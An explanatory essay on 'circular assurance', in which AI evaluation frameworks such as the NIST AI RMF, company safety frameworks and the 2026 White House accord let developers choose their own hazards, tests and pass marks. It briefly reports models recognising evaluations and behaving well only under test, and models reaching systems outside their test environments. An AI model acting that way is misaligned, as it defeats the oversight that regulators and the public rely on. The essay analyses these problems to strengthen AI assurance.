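# Circular assurance: AI evaluation frameworks that defer to the developer's own methods

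## What makes an assurance circular

AI developers test their systems for faulty and dangerous behaviour, and regulators, customers and the public want to know whether the testing was good enough. Many of the laws, standards and company policies that govern AI let the developer decide what is good enough. The developer chooses which dangers to look for, how to look for them, and what result counts as a pass, and someone then confirms that the system passed by those criteria.

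*Circular assurance* is a finding that a system is acceptable, based on a standard that the evaluated party chose. The phrase is a description, not an established term. The evaluated party is usually an AI developer, though the same arrangement exists in older fields such as food processing and employment law. A circular finding can be true, since some developers set demanding standards and meet them. But a lax standard produces the same finding, and an outsider who sees only the finding cannot tell whether the standard was demanding or lax.

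### Evaluation, audit and assurance

*Evaluation* is the broadest term, covering any attempt to find out what a system does or could do, from a set of exam questions to weeks of deliberate misuse by hired experts. An *audit* is narrower. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) adopts a definition in which auditors judge a system by "a specific set of criteria" and report to the company, the public or a regulator. In the paper's usage, *assurance* covers how the system was built as well as its results, continues throughout the system's life, and aims more at improvement than at blame. The paper borrows this distinction from accounting, where an auditor checks a firm's records against its actual dealings and an assurance engagement also covers how the firm produces those records.

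Usage varies, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge, and many writers call all of this auditing. Auditors need criteria, and assurance concerns a system's "expected properties", but neither definition specifies who writes the criteria or decides which properties to expect. This gap matters more than the differences in usage.

In a *conformity audit*, the auditor checks whether a company did what a given document requires, and the company may have written the document itself. In an *adequacy assessment*, the assessor judges whether what the company does is enough to keep risk acceptable. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) makes this distinction for frontier safety frameworks, which are developers' own published policies for finding, measuring and limiting catastrophic risks from their most capable models. Suppose a framework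 promises that, before each release, specialists will spend two days trying to make the model help with a biological weapon. A conformity auditor would check the logs for the two days, while an adequacy assessor would ask whether two days is long enough to find anything and whether these were the right specialists.

Conformity audits are useful. Homewood and colleagues point out that very few people can see whether a company keeps to its framework, and that even board members and employees on other projects may be unable to. They cite research from other fields in which staff perform better when they expect an audit, and they note that employees may tell a reviewer about problems they had kept from senior management. A reviewer also adds some outside judgement when turning a loosely worded framework into a list of checkable items.

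None of this is circular if the conclusion is only that the company kept its promise. It becomes circular when a regulator, a customer or a journalist takes the kept promise as proof that the system is safe. Homewood and colleagues warn that an inaccurate review can create a false sense of security. Accurate reviews can also do this if readers mistake them for adequacy assessments.

### Five choices

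Any finding that an AI system is acceptable depends on five choices:

1. which hazards to test for;
2. which method to use;
3. where the pass mark lies;
4. who produces the evidence;
5. who judges the result and decides what follows.

A standard consists of the hazards to test for, the method of testing and the pass mark. An assurance is circular to the extent that the evaluated party sets these. For example, a legislature can name the hazard but leave the method open, or a regulator can prescribe a method but no pass mark.

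People often confuse circularity with *self-reporting* and *conflict of interest*, but both can occur when an outside body sets the standard. Self-reporting concerns who produces the evidence. Taxpayers report their own income, and some of them lie, but the tax authority defines what income is. A conflict of interest concerns the judge. A laboratory paid by a carmaker to run a government crash test has a reason to go easy on its client, but the government still sets the test.

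A finding can be circular even when the auditor has no financial tie to the developer, has full access to its systems, and reports honestly. Suppose such an auditor reruns every test and reports that the model scored below the danger threshold, which the developer set in its own policy. The auditor's honesty is good evidence for the score but no evidence that the threshold is in the right place.

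The usual proposed remedy is an outside evaluator, whose independence addresses bias, but an evaluator without a rubric may well end up using the developer's. Kim and colleagues recommend third parties to reduce bias, and their prototype also includes a rubric of good practice that they compiled. They tried it on a document-tagging tool in a large private firm and on a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance. In both trials, the criteria came from outside the team that had built the tool.

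### How much a pass is worth

A small calculation with invented numbers shows how much evidence a circular pass carries. Suppose that 90% of systems of some kind are acceptable, so that a reader who knows nothing else about a system gives it a 90% chance. Suppose also that there is a test which acceptable systems pass 95% of the time and unacceptable ones 20% of the time. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, is:

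P(acceptable | pass) = P(pass | acceptable) × P(acceptable) ÷ P(pass)

P(pass), the overall share of systems that pass, is 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.875. The probability that a passing system is acceptable is therefore 0.855 ÷ 0.875, or 97.7%. In a batch of 1,000 systems, 855 of the 900 acceptable ones pass, along with 20 of the 100 unacceptable ones. Only 45 of the 125 systems that fail are acceptable, so a fail lowers the probability that a system is acceptable from 90% to 36%.

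That calculation assumes one test, fixed in advance by somebody other than the developer. If the developer can instead choose from ten independent tests of the same quality and publish any one that the system passed, an acceptable system is almost certain to pass at least one. An unacceptable system fails all ten with probability 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11%, so its developer has a pass to publish in the other 89% of cases. The probability that a system with a published pass is acceptable is then 0.90 ÷ (0.90 + 0.0893), or 91.0%. If the developer sets the pass mark after seeing the result, every system passes, and the probability stays at 90%, the same as before testing.

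| The developer's freedom | Unacceptable systems that pass | Chance that a passing system is acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| None (one fixed test) | 20% | 97.7% |
| Any passed test out of two | 36% | 96.1% |
| Any passed test out of three | 49% | 94.9% |
| Any passed test out of five | 67% | 93.0% |
| Any passed test out of ten | 89% | 91.0% |
| Pass mark set after the result | 100% | 90.0% |

Every published pass in this example is genuine, so an auditor who checked one would confirm it, and the 91.0% would not change. The problem is that the reader doesn't see the unpublished results. An unacceptable system passes two tests out of ten on average and an acceptable one passes nine or ten, so a reader who saw all ten results could usually tell whether the system was acceptable.

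Unlike these tests, real tests of the same hazard are correlated, so a model that passes one will tend to pass the next. This leaves the developer less room to pick a favorable test. If all ten tests gave the same answer for every system, choosing among them would gain the developer nothing and the figure would return to 97.7%. Most real cases probably lie somewhere between independence and complete agreement, and people outside the company are badly placed to know where.

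The example also assumes a developer who wants to pass. A developer who wants to find out whether the system is acceptable can use the same freedom to pick a sharper test than a regulator would have known to require. If only 5% of unacceptable systems passed that test, a pass would raise the probability that the system is acceptable to 99.4%. Much of the case for leaving tests to developers rests on this possibility. But both developers report their result as "passed", so the reader has to guess which kind of developer ran the test.

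### A comparator outside the company

A practical test for circularity comes from Just Security's *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting*, which the online law and policy journal published in June 2026. It is whether a regulator can use a rule to "evaluate a provider's compliance against something other than the provider's own choices". (A provider, in the language of European law, is roughly the company that develops an AI system and puts it on the market.)

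The article describes how rules come to fail this test. Legislators require accuracy, fairness or human oversight in general terms and leave the details to technical standards, which arrive late or never. *For the Future of AI Governance, Look to Asia* (Haggard and McKinney, 2026) reports that late standards in the European Union delayed the main duties for standalone high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027. Meanwhile, providers write internal documents explaining how their systems meet the general requirements. When somebody suffers harm and complains, courts and regulators rely on those documents because they have nothing else, so the provider's own account determines what the law means in practice.

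Just Security's main illustration is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax administration relied on an algorithm that scored each benefit claim for fraud risk. Officials falsely accused some 26,000 families, and the accusations fell more heavily on parents from immigrant families. No published standard set an acceptable error rate or an adequate level of human review. The article argues that, as a result, nothing outside the agency forced a correction before the harm built up. This may overstate the importance of a published error rate limit, since officials can ignore a benchmark. Still, an outsider who had obtained the algorithm's error rate would have had no benchmark to compare it with.

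A rule can pass the Just Security test and still be a poor rule. US federal guidelines from 1978 set out how employers can show that a hiring test does not discriminate, including how to measure pass rates by group and what gap counts as a problem. Employers did not choose these criteria, so those who meet them have met an outside standard. But the agencies that wrote the guidelines had paper-and-pencil aptitude tests in mind, and the guidelines fit machine-learning tools badly. A rule that avoids circularity gives the regulator an outside standard for comparison, but that standard may still measure the wrong thing.

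### Where the idea comes from

The regulation scholars Coglianese and Lazer (2003) described this arrangement in *Management-Based Regulation*, well before the current debate about AI. They sorted rules by the stage of a firm's work at which the government intervenes. Technology-based rules prescribe equipment or steps, and performance-based rules prescribe results. Under *management-based regulation*, the government intervenes at the planning stage. The firm must identify its hazards, write procedures to control them and check its own performance, but it has wide freedom over what the plan contains. Coglianese and Lazer concluded that this can work well where firms differ greatly and where regulators have trouble monitoring results. They also noted that it can be unclear what counts as good management.

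In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture imposed a food safety system called Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points (HACCP) on meat and poultry processors. A processor lists the hazards at each stage of production, identifies the points at which it can control them, and sets a limit for each point. The firm therefore chooses the hazards, the method and the pass mark, and it keeps most of the records. The assurance would be circular if it rested on the firm's plan alone, but government inspectors can take their own samples, and a firm that ships contaminated food breaks the rules whatever its plan contains.

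Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, recommend management-based regulation for AI, which they consider too varied for uniform tests. As evidence that this approach has reduced risk elsewhere, they cite declines in foodborne illness after the adoption of HACCP and in toxic air pollution in states with laws that made firms plan to prevent it. They would also allow for outside audits and, in some cases, a regulator's approval of the firm's plan.

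HACCP's record is encouraging, but researchers could tell it had worked because they could count illnesses, a measure no meat packer had chosen. Coglianese and Crum themselves observe that the AI outputs of concern are often too many or too ill-defined for an outside regulator to track. These conditions favor management-based regulation, but they also give outsiders the least chance of learning whether it works.

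Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, came to a related view by studying auditors. In *The Audit Society* (1997), he described how auditing spread through British public life, including hospitals, schools and universities, and how its focus changed. Auditors who could not inspect the work itself inspected the organisation's systems for controlling it, and organisations responded by building systems that an auditor could follow. Such an auditor can assess the controls accurately and know very little about the teaching or the surgery. Power's argument was largely conceptual, and he left open how often audits go wrong in this way.

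Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law, measured something close to circular assurance in the US courts. The civil rights laws of the 1960s prohibited employment discrimination but left it unclear what employers had to do to comply. Employers responded by creating grievance procedures, anti-harassment policies and equal opportunity offices. *When organizations rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) analysed a random sample of 1,024 federal employment discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999. Over that period, judges became more likely to infer from the mere presence of such structures that the employer had not discriminated. Edelman calls this *legal endogeneity*, meaning that the law comes to take its content from the organisations it governs. Judges deferred most when plaintiffs had little power and when the legal question depended on something judges could not observe, such as an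 employer's intent. A regulator who has to judge a model's hidden tendencies is in much the same position.

Krieger, Best and Edelman (2015), in *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose*, used the same data to find out who won. Employers were much more likely to win when judges relied on the structures without asking whether they worked. The pattern was especially strong among liberal judges, who otherwise tended to favour plaintiffs. An analysis of written opinions cannot fully separate the effect of deference from the strength of the employer's case. But bias towards employers is unlikely to explain the liberal judges' decisions, so the finding fits better with a fault in the standard than in the judges.

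*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of empirical research, applies the idea to AI under the name *symbolic compliance*. Companies adopt governance structures, documents or review processes that satisfy a regulator but change practice and risk very little. Such structures are not always empty, and *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019), an article on Edelman's book *Working Law*, treats the question of when they might be effective as open. Krieger and colleagues summarise studies that give part of an answer. Diversity training, diversity evaluations and networking programmes did little for women and minorities. Compliance agreements with the federal office that oversees government contractors, which set goals and timetables and held employers accountable for them, did increase the number of female and minority managers.

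## The NIST AI Risk Management Framework

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is the US government's agency for measurement and technical standards. It does not regulate AI companies. In the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, Congress directed NIST to write guidance on managing the risks of AI. NIST held workshops, took comments on two drafts, and published the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* in 2023. The framework is voluntary for any organisation that builds, buys or uses AI.

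NIST divides AI risk management into four functions. *Govern* covers policies, responsibilities and culture. *Map* is working out what a system is for and whom it could harm, *measure* is testing it, and *manage* is acting on the results, which can mean abandoning the system. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) lists the functions' 72 numbered subcategories, each of which describes an outcome, such as a documented decision or a completed evaluation. NIST says the subcategories are not a checklist and that some organisations may choose to use only some of them.

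The framework also names seven characteristics of a trustworthy system: in short, reliability, safety, security, accountability, explainability, privacy and fairness. This gives every user the same broad list of concerns, but NIST leaves the metrics and exact thresholds for each characteristic to human judgement.

### How the organisation sets its own pass mark

Five subcategories together produce the finding that a system is safe enough to use.

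| Subcategory | What the organisation does | What it gets to choose |
|---|---|---|
| MAP 1.5 | Determines and documents its risk tolerances | How much risk is acceptable |
| MEASURE 1.1 | Selects metrics, starting with the most significant risks, and records what it will not or cannot measure | What to measure, and how |
| MEASURE 2.6 | Demonstrates that the system is safe and that the remaining risk is within its tolerance | What counts as a demonstration |
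| MEASURE 2.13 | Evaluates how well its own metrics and test processes work | What counts as working well |
| MANAGE 1.1 | Determines whether the system does its job and whether to go ahead | The final decision |

*Risk tolerance* is the amount of risk an organisation is prepared to bear in pursuit of its goals. NIST states that the framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance". This matters most for MEASURE 2.6, the subcategory closest to a verdict on the system. The organisation sets the pass mark for that verdict under MAP 1.5, chooses the method under MEASURE 1.1 and identifies the hazards under the map function, so it supplies the whole standard. MEASURE 2.13 could in principle catch a bad metric, but the organisation that chose the metric also carries out this check, and NIST sets no criterion for it.

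Under GOVERN 1.3, an organisation also uses its risk tolerance to decide how much risk management to do. A firm that accepts a lot of risk can therefore justify less testing, and it will probably find fewer problems.

NIST publishes a companion Playbook of suggested actions, which is also voluntary. *Framing the Risk Management Framework* (Winters and Fergusson, 2023), written for the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US advocacy group, lists the Playbook's suggestions for the measure function. Several let organisations set their own standards. For example, the Playbook suggests that organisations define acceptable limits for a system's performance and acceptable differences in performance between groups of people. They would base the acceptable differences on their own governance policies and business requirements as well as on the law.

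One suggestion in the Playbook is to document the criteria for selecting metrics and to include metrics that the organisation considered but did not use. This addresses a developer's freedom to pick a favourable test, because an outsider with that record could ask about tests missing from the published results. It does little for outsiders who never see the record.

### Two firms with the same hiring tool

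Suppose two employers, Alder and Birch, buy the same software for screening job applications. Both worry that it will turn away people who could do the job. Each tries it on past applications, and in both trials it rejects 12% of the applicants whom experienced recruiters consider qualified.

Alder set its tolerance for such mistakes at 5%, so it has recruiters reread every rejection, which lowers the rate to 4%. It then starts using the tool. Birch set its tolerance at 15% and does so at once. If each firm receives 10,000 applications a year from qualified people, Alder wrongly rejects 400 of them and Birch 1,200.

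Both firms followed the framework. Each documented a tolerance, chose a metric, compared the result with the tolerance and made a decision. Each can truthfully tell applicants that it manages its hiring software according to the NIST AI RMF, and an applicant who hears this from both cannot tell them apart.

A third employer, Cedar, could get a favorable result by choosing a different metric. Suppose Cedar has 10,000 past applications, 1,000 of them from qualified people, and measures how often the tool agrees with its recruiters. The tool wrongly rejects 120 qualified applicants and wrongly accepts 180 unqualified ones, so it agrees with the recruiters in 97% of cases. If Cedar's target is 95%, the tool passes, and Cedar may never calculate that the tool rejects 12% of qualified applicants. Agreement is high mainly because most applicants are unqualified and easy to reject.

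The framework is still better than having no process. Birch has had to write down its 15% tolerance, and a court, a customer or a new head of personnel who found the figure could ask why it was so high. But none of the 72 subcategories expressly calls for an organisation to publish its tolerance.

### Criteria from outside the organisation

Birch would have less freedom if the question were whether the tool favours men. NIST advises organisations to follow existing legal, professional or industry criteria for risk. For hiring, the 1978 federal guidelines deal with gaps in pass rates between groups, and a New York City law fixes the metric for bias audits of hiring tools. NIST says an organisation should define a "reasonable" tolerance of its own only where no guidelines exist. It does not say who would judge whether a tolerance is reasonable.

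The AI RMF is therefore about as demanding as the rules that already apply to a particular use. A hospital or bank uses criteria from its regulators, while the developer of a general-purpose chatbot has far fewer existing criteria to draw on.

MEASURE 1.3 calls for regular assessments involving internal experts who did not build the system "and/or independent assessors", so an organisation can satisfy this using only its own staff. The same subcategory provides for consulting users, outside experts and affected communities, but only "as necessary per organizational risk tolerance". Birch could therefore also give its high tolerance as the reason for not asking applicants what they think of a 15% error rate. Even a fully independent assessor would have no criteria to apply, because the framework contains none.

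NIST comes closest to setting an external threshold in its advice on when to stop. It says development and deployment should cease when a system presents unacceptable risk, such as when significant harm is imminent, severe harm is already occurring, or the risk is catastrophic. These examples would make it harder to justify continuing in an obvious emergency, but in less obvious cases the organisation still has to decide what is unacceptable.

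Complaints and accidents may be a better check, since an organisation does not choose them. Under MEASURE 3.3, it sets up ways for users and affected communities to report problems and appeal against outcomes, and it builds this feedback into its evaluation. Under MAP 5.1, public reports of incidents can inform its estimates of harm. This works only for failures that people notice, and a qualified applicant whom Birch's tool rejects will usually not know the tool made a mistake.

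NIST acknowledges that there is no consensus on robust ways to measure AI risk, and that a framework of this kind may not yet be readily applicable in some contexts. In 2023 it also left evaluating the framework's effectiveness to future work, and encouraged users to assess for themselves whether it had helped them.

Much of this is reasonable in a management tool, since a firm has to use its own limits to check whether it is keeping to them. But this approach gives people outside the firm much less to rely on.

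### Later NIST guidance on testing

NIST has posted a notice that it is revising the framework, without giving a publication date. The 2023 version, in which NIST promised a formal review by 2028, remains current. In the meantime, NIST has produced three documents about testing, which it calls TEVV (test, evaluation, verification and validation).

NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025) is an outline for an international standard. NIST intends to write a full draft and submit it to the American committee that contributes to ISO and IEC, two international standards bodies. NIST chose not to prescribe test methods because it considers the field to be changing too quickly. The standard would instead define terms and help organisations derive tests from their own objectives. As of July 30, 2026, NIST still listed only an outline for this standard, while a companion draft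 on documentation had reached its first full public version.

The definitions could help. *Verification* means checking that a system meets its specification, and *validation* means checking that it meets the needs of a particular use. A developer can verify a product against a specification it wrote, but validation depends on knowing what the customer needs, so a customer who validates a product uses a standard the developer did not choose. This protects customers better than it protects other people. In the hiring example, the tool may meet the needs of Birch, the customer, very well while turning away applicants who deserve a job.

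The second document, NIST AI 800-2, concerns automated benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks that a computer can score. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the draft in January 2026 and invited comments until the end of March. The practices cover defining objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST aims to make evaluations more valid, transparent and reproducible.

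Of the three documents, this one probably narrows a developer's choices the most. If a developer follows good reporting practice, a reader can more easily notice that a benchmark measures the wrong thing, or repeat the test. But the practices are voluntary, and even when a benchmark is well run, somebody still has to decide what score is good enough.

NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) introduced a third draft, NIST AI 200-2, in August, with comments due by October 6. It sets out a method for building a customised assessment. A system goes through "Events", which use "Tools" and produce data on "Blocks" related to whatever the organisation wants to measure.

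Marks (2026), in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, describes the draft's four stages. The organisation states its objectives, builds the assessment, takes the measurements, and then interprets and questions the results. The draft has no standard list of tests that every system must pass, and Marks, a risk consultant, approves. In his experience, organisations get good at proving that they completed an assessment without proving that they assessed the right risk, and he fears that a universal test would make this worse. He suggests asking what the evaluation was meant to find out, why the organisation chose these measurements, what limited the results, and what it didn't test.

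An honest firm would learn from those questions, but AI 200-2 leaves all five choices to the organisation. If Birch's objective is to fill vacancies quickly and cheaply, it can design a careful assessment around speed and cost that gives little weight to wrongful rejections.

### Legal protection for firms that follow the framework

Texas has attached legal consequences to this voluntary guidance. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 1, 2026, prohibits certain uses of AI, such as developing or deploying a system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. The state attorney general enforces it. A company has a defence if it discovers a violation through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's Generative AI Profile, a 2024 supplement to the AI RMF, or with another recognised risk framework.

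Colorado included a similar defence in its 2024 AI Act, which legislators postponed in 2025 before it took effect. As passed, the act protected a company that discovered and cured a violation and otherwise complied with the AI RMF or a comparable framework. It also made the AI RMF one of the standards for judging whether a company that used high-risk AI had a reasonable risk management programme.

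Neither defence is entirely circular, because the legislature defines what counts as a violation and the company must at least have found the problem. The weak point is the requirement to comply with the framework. NIST wrote the AI RMF as a set of outcomes that users may choose from, so it is unclear what would count as failing to comply. A court would probably look for a documented tolerance, a set of metrics and a record of decisions, and Birch could produce these as easily as Alder.

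A court could also supply the missing standard itself by deciding whether a 15% error rate is "reasonable", the word NIST uses. Edelman's research on employment cases gives some reason to doubt that courts will do this often, because judges in those cases increasingly accepted the existence of a compliance structure as evidence of fair treatment.

### The case for leaving tests open

NIST had serious reasons for not writing a list of tests. The most obvious is that uses of AI differ so much. Frazier, Jones and Patja (2024), in *Elliot Jones on the Importance and Current Limitations of AI Testing*, compare AI with cars, which a tester can drive into a wall. Elliot Jones, a researcher at the Ada Lovelace Institute in Britain who had co-written a report on AI testing, thinks a similar test exists for a system that reads chest X-rays, because everyone knows what it is for. A *foundation model*,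 a general-purpose model that other companies adapt for their own products, may end up in schools, banks and clinics, and its developer does not know in advance how people will use it. A test that suits one of these settings may be useless in another.

This argument supports leaving the choice of tests open for foundation models much better than it does for specialised products, such as hiring tools and X-ray readers, which have a known purpose. The AI RMF gives developers of both the same freedom.

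The science of testing is also immature, and NIST lists many of the difficulties in its outline. Results are often only probabilities, and they go out of date as systems and their surroundings change. A model may do well in an evaluation and behave differently in use. Testers can cover only a small fraction of the situations a complex system will encounter. For large language models, some properties are probably impossible to establish with certainty.

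Jones illustrates what this means for a legislator with an existing benchmark that uses multiple-choice questions to test a model's knowledge relevant to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. A high score shows that the model has stored the knowledge, but not whether anybody could use the model to cause mass casualties, and Jones says that nobody yet knows how to infer the second from the first. A law that prescribed this benchmark would give official standing to a measurement whose link to the harm is unknown.

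Fixed tests that work well at first can also lose their value. Urs Gasser, Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Fabienne Marco make this argument in *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, a summer 2026 essay in Issues in Science and Technology. They start from *Goodhart's law*, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. For example, schools teach to the test, and managers whose bonuses depend on revenue neglect long-term profit.

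The essay's clearest evidence from AI is that benchmark questions have leaked into training data. OpenAI disclosed in its GPT-4 technical report that it had inadvertently trained the model on material from several standard benchmarks, and analysts found similar contamination with Meta's Llama 2. Later gains on public leaderboards came partly from real ability and partly from familiarity with the questions, and outsiders had trouble separating the two. The essay also cites evidence that advanced models can recognise when someone is evaluating them, which would let a model behave well only during the test.

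The paper goes further and describes models as learning from an evaluation while it is still going on. This seems overstated. A model's parameters normally stay fixed during an evaluation, and the developer adapts the model to the test through later training. But that adaptation is enough for the paper's argument, because a developer who knows the test and competes on the score has a strong incentive to train for it.

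### Objections from critics and from companies

In its comments on the framework's second draft, the ACLU (2022), a US civil liberties organisation, said that a company is unlikely to give up a profitable product just because voluntary guidance invites it to consider doing so. The ACLU expected companies to put profit first unless a regulator or a binding agreement with a third party enforced the framework.

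The ACLU's own comments show that companies sometimes withdraw AI systems without an outside standard. Amazon scrapped a hiring program that was biased against women, and Microsoft withdrew tools that inferred people's emotions and gender from images. However, Amazon's program was also inefficient, which made it easy to give up.

The ACLU also objected that the draft did not make clear who would decide which risks were "highest". The final text leaves that decision to the organisation, which is not what the ACLU wanted. The ACLU further complained that affected communities had no power over which risks an organisation would measure. In the final version, they still have only a consultative role.

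A health care example shows why the choice of measure matters. Some American hospitals decided who needed extra care by using an algorithm that predicted patients' future medical costs. Black patients had less access to care and less money to spend on it, so they cost less than equally ill white patients, and the algorithm ranked them as less sick. It could still have done well on a test of how accurately it predicted costs. To find the fault, somebody had to ask whether cost was the right thing to predict, and the ACLU argues that people who knew the setting would have been more likely to ask.

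As one remedy, the ACLU proposed that organisations publicly list, in advance, the conditions under which they would abandon a system. Organisations would still choose these conditions and could make them lenient, but they could no longer change them after seeing the result without anyone noticing.

Some companies would apparently welcome less freedom over testing. In the interview with Frazier and colleagues, Jones reports hearing from companies and academics that they would love regulators to tell them which evaluations they need. This is one researcher's summary from August 2024, and it does not show how many companies felt this way. They may also have wanted legal cover, since a firm that has run the prescribed tests can point to them when something goes wrong. Even so, Jones's account is hard to reconcile with the idea that developers need complete freedom over testing.

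The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, takes a position in between. Writing for the Chamber in *C TEC Comment Zero Draft TEVV*, Richards (2025) praises voluntary standards for their flexibility. He also asks NIST to standardise the classification of severity and risk, and to make adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail, a core part of the standard. A shared severity scale would make different firms' risk tolerances easier to compare, though it would not set a pass mark for any of them.

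Much of the case for open tests concerns methods, and it is a weaker reason to let developers choose the pass mark. The Volkswagen emissions scandal, which Gasser and his co-authors use as an example of gaming, illustrates the difference. Volkswagen wrote software that detected an official emissions test and changed the car's performance during it. The test procedure failed, but the legal limit on emissions remained useful because investigators could measure the cars' emissions on the road and compare them with a number that Volkswagen had not chosen.

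For AI, a regulator could likewise set a limit on some kinds of harm and leave the method of measurement open. NIST would presumably answer that acceptable risk also depends on context. Immature measurement is another obstacle, because a limit means little if two sensible methods give very different figures. To cap wrongful rejections by hiring tools, a regulator would have to define a qualified applicant, which is difficult but possible. Capping a chatbot's tendency to deceive its users would be much harder, since there is no agreed unit of deception. The case for outside limits is therefore strongest for specialised tools.

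The danger of gaming is also no reason to let developers choose their own tests. Jones points out that a company running a benchmark on its own model can see the answers as well as choose the test. He prefers evaluations built by government institutes because companies don't know exactly what those tests will contain. Such tests can change from year to year, so an outside standard need not be fixed.

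Gasser and his co-authors also want outsiders involved. In Issues in Science and Technology, they propose using several measures that constrain one another, evaluators with different incentives, and periodic independent reviews of whether each metric still measures what it should. Every major evaluation framework would have a sunset clause and lapse unless someone revalidated it. Under MEASURE 2.13 of the AI RMF, a developer decides for itself whether its metrics still work. Gasser and his co-authors would give that judgement to a regulator, a standards organisation or another body set up to examine the tests themselves, though they believe no existing AI governance institution can do this yet.

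## Voluntary commitments and the companies' own safety frameworks

NIST wrote its framework for any organisation that uses AI. The few companies that build the most capable models have also made promises to governments about how they will test those models. This section covers their voluntary commitments to the Biden White House in 2023 and at a summit in Seoul in 2024, and their voluntary accord with President Trump in September 2026. The Seoul commitments led companies to publish frontier safety frameworks, in which they set their own thresholds for catastrophic risk.

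### Three sets of promises

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, made eight commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in 2024. They promised internal and external *red-teaming*, in which people deliberately try to get harmful behaviour out of a model, with particular attention to hazards including biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, models that copy themselves, and bias. The companies would design the tests, drawing on independent experts. The red-teaming promise set no pass mark, so a company could have found that a model gave good advice on making nerve gas and released it without breaking that promise.

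In the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024, sixteen companies, including some from China, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. They also agreed to explain how they chose the thresholds, to give examples of intolerable situations, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risk below the thresholds. That last promise is the strongest in any of the three texts, but each company sets its own thresholds and assesses whether its model has crossed them. The companies were to take input from "trusted actors", including their home governments "as appropriate", but no government received a veto.

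Trump and six company leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. The company signatories were OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Sundar Pichai (Google), Mark Zuckerberg (Meta), Jensen Huang (Nvidia) and Elon Musk (xAI). Amazon and Microsoft, which had joined voluntary commitments in both 2023 and 2024, did not sign.

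The accord consists mainly of four "layers of controls and audits", and much of its wording appears in the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). Each company will monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether they behave as their developers want) in areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and make sure its models do not hack into other systems. An internal team will check these controls, and an independent external auditor or evaluator will assess them. A board committee will receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

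The auditor assesses whether the controls "are operating as intended". Since the company decides what it intends, this is a conformity audit. Suppose a company designs its monitoring to detect a break-in by one of its models within 24 hours. The auditor can confirm that the monitoring does this, but the accord does not require anyone outside the company to judge whether 24 hours is fast enough. The four layers also include no threshold of intolerable risk and no promise to hold back a model.

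The clause on hacking is probably the least circular part, because a hospital or bank that finds an AI model in its network can complain no matter how well the controls worked by the developer's own standards. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed incidents in which models reached systems outside their test environments.

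| Choice | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | White House, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazards | Partly listed in the text | Company decides which risks are severe | Partly listed in the text |
| Method | Company, with outside experts | Company | Company |
| Pass mark | None | Company, with outside input | None |
| Evidence | Company and outside red-teamers | Company, and outside evaluators "as appropriate" | Company and an external auditor |
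| Final decision | Company | Company | Company, with a board committee overseeing |

### Putting the 2026 accord into practice

In December 2026 the White House and the six companies agreed on two deadlines, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. The companies will form an internal team and hire an external auditor by December 31, and have "minimum internal standards" for their controls by January 31, 2027. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

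An auditor may therefore start work a month before the company is required to have standards to audit against. An auditor who starts early could push for stricter standards. But in the Fortune article *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026), Avani Desai argues that an evaluator who helped design a company's controls may not be objective about them. Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells AI assurance, so she has a commercial interest in the subject.

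Desai mainly objects that the accord does not define who is qualified to assess a company, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. Most of her remedies, such as minimum qualifications and disclosure of commercial ties, would improve the assessors without changing the standard they apply. She also wants assessors to use defined criteria, which would reduce circularity if someone other than the developer defined them.

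Those criteria might come from the industry as a whole. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, and the accord leaves open the possibility of turning its measures into law. With a joint standard, no single company would choose the criteria alone, although the six companies could still agree on a standard that is easy to meet. Juan Londono of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, sees the accord as a path to a standard for self-regulation and calls it in many ways a positive step, with questions still unanswered (*The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono, 2026).

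Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing", while Amodei told reporters it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Two weeks before the signing, Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US advocacy group, said outside testing also needs standards for measurement, ways to tell outsiders about failed checks, and a duty to fix the faults that testers find (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*). The accord includes a promise to fix faults, but it creates no legal duty and no penalty.

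### How well companies kept the 2023 commitments

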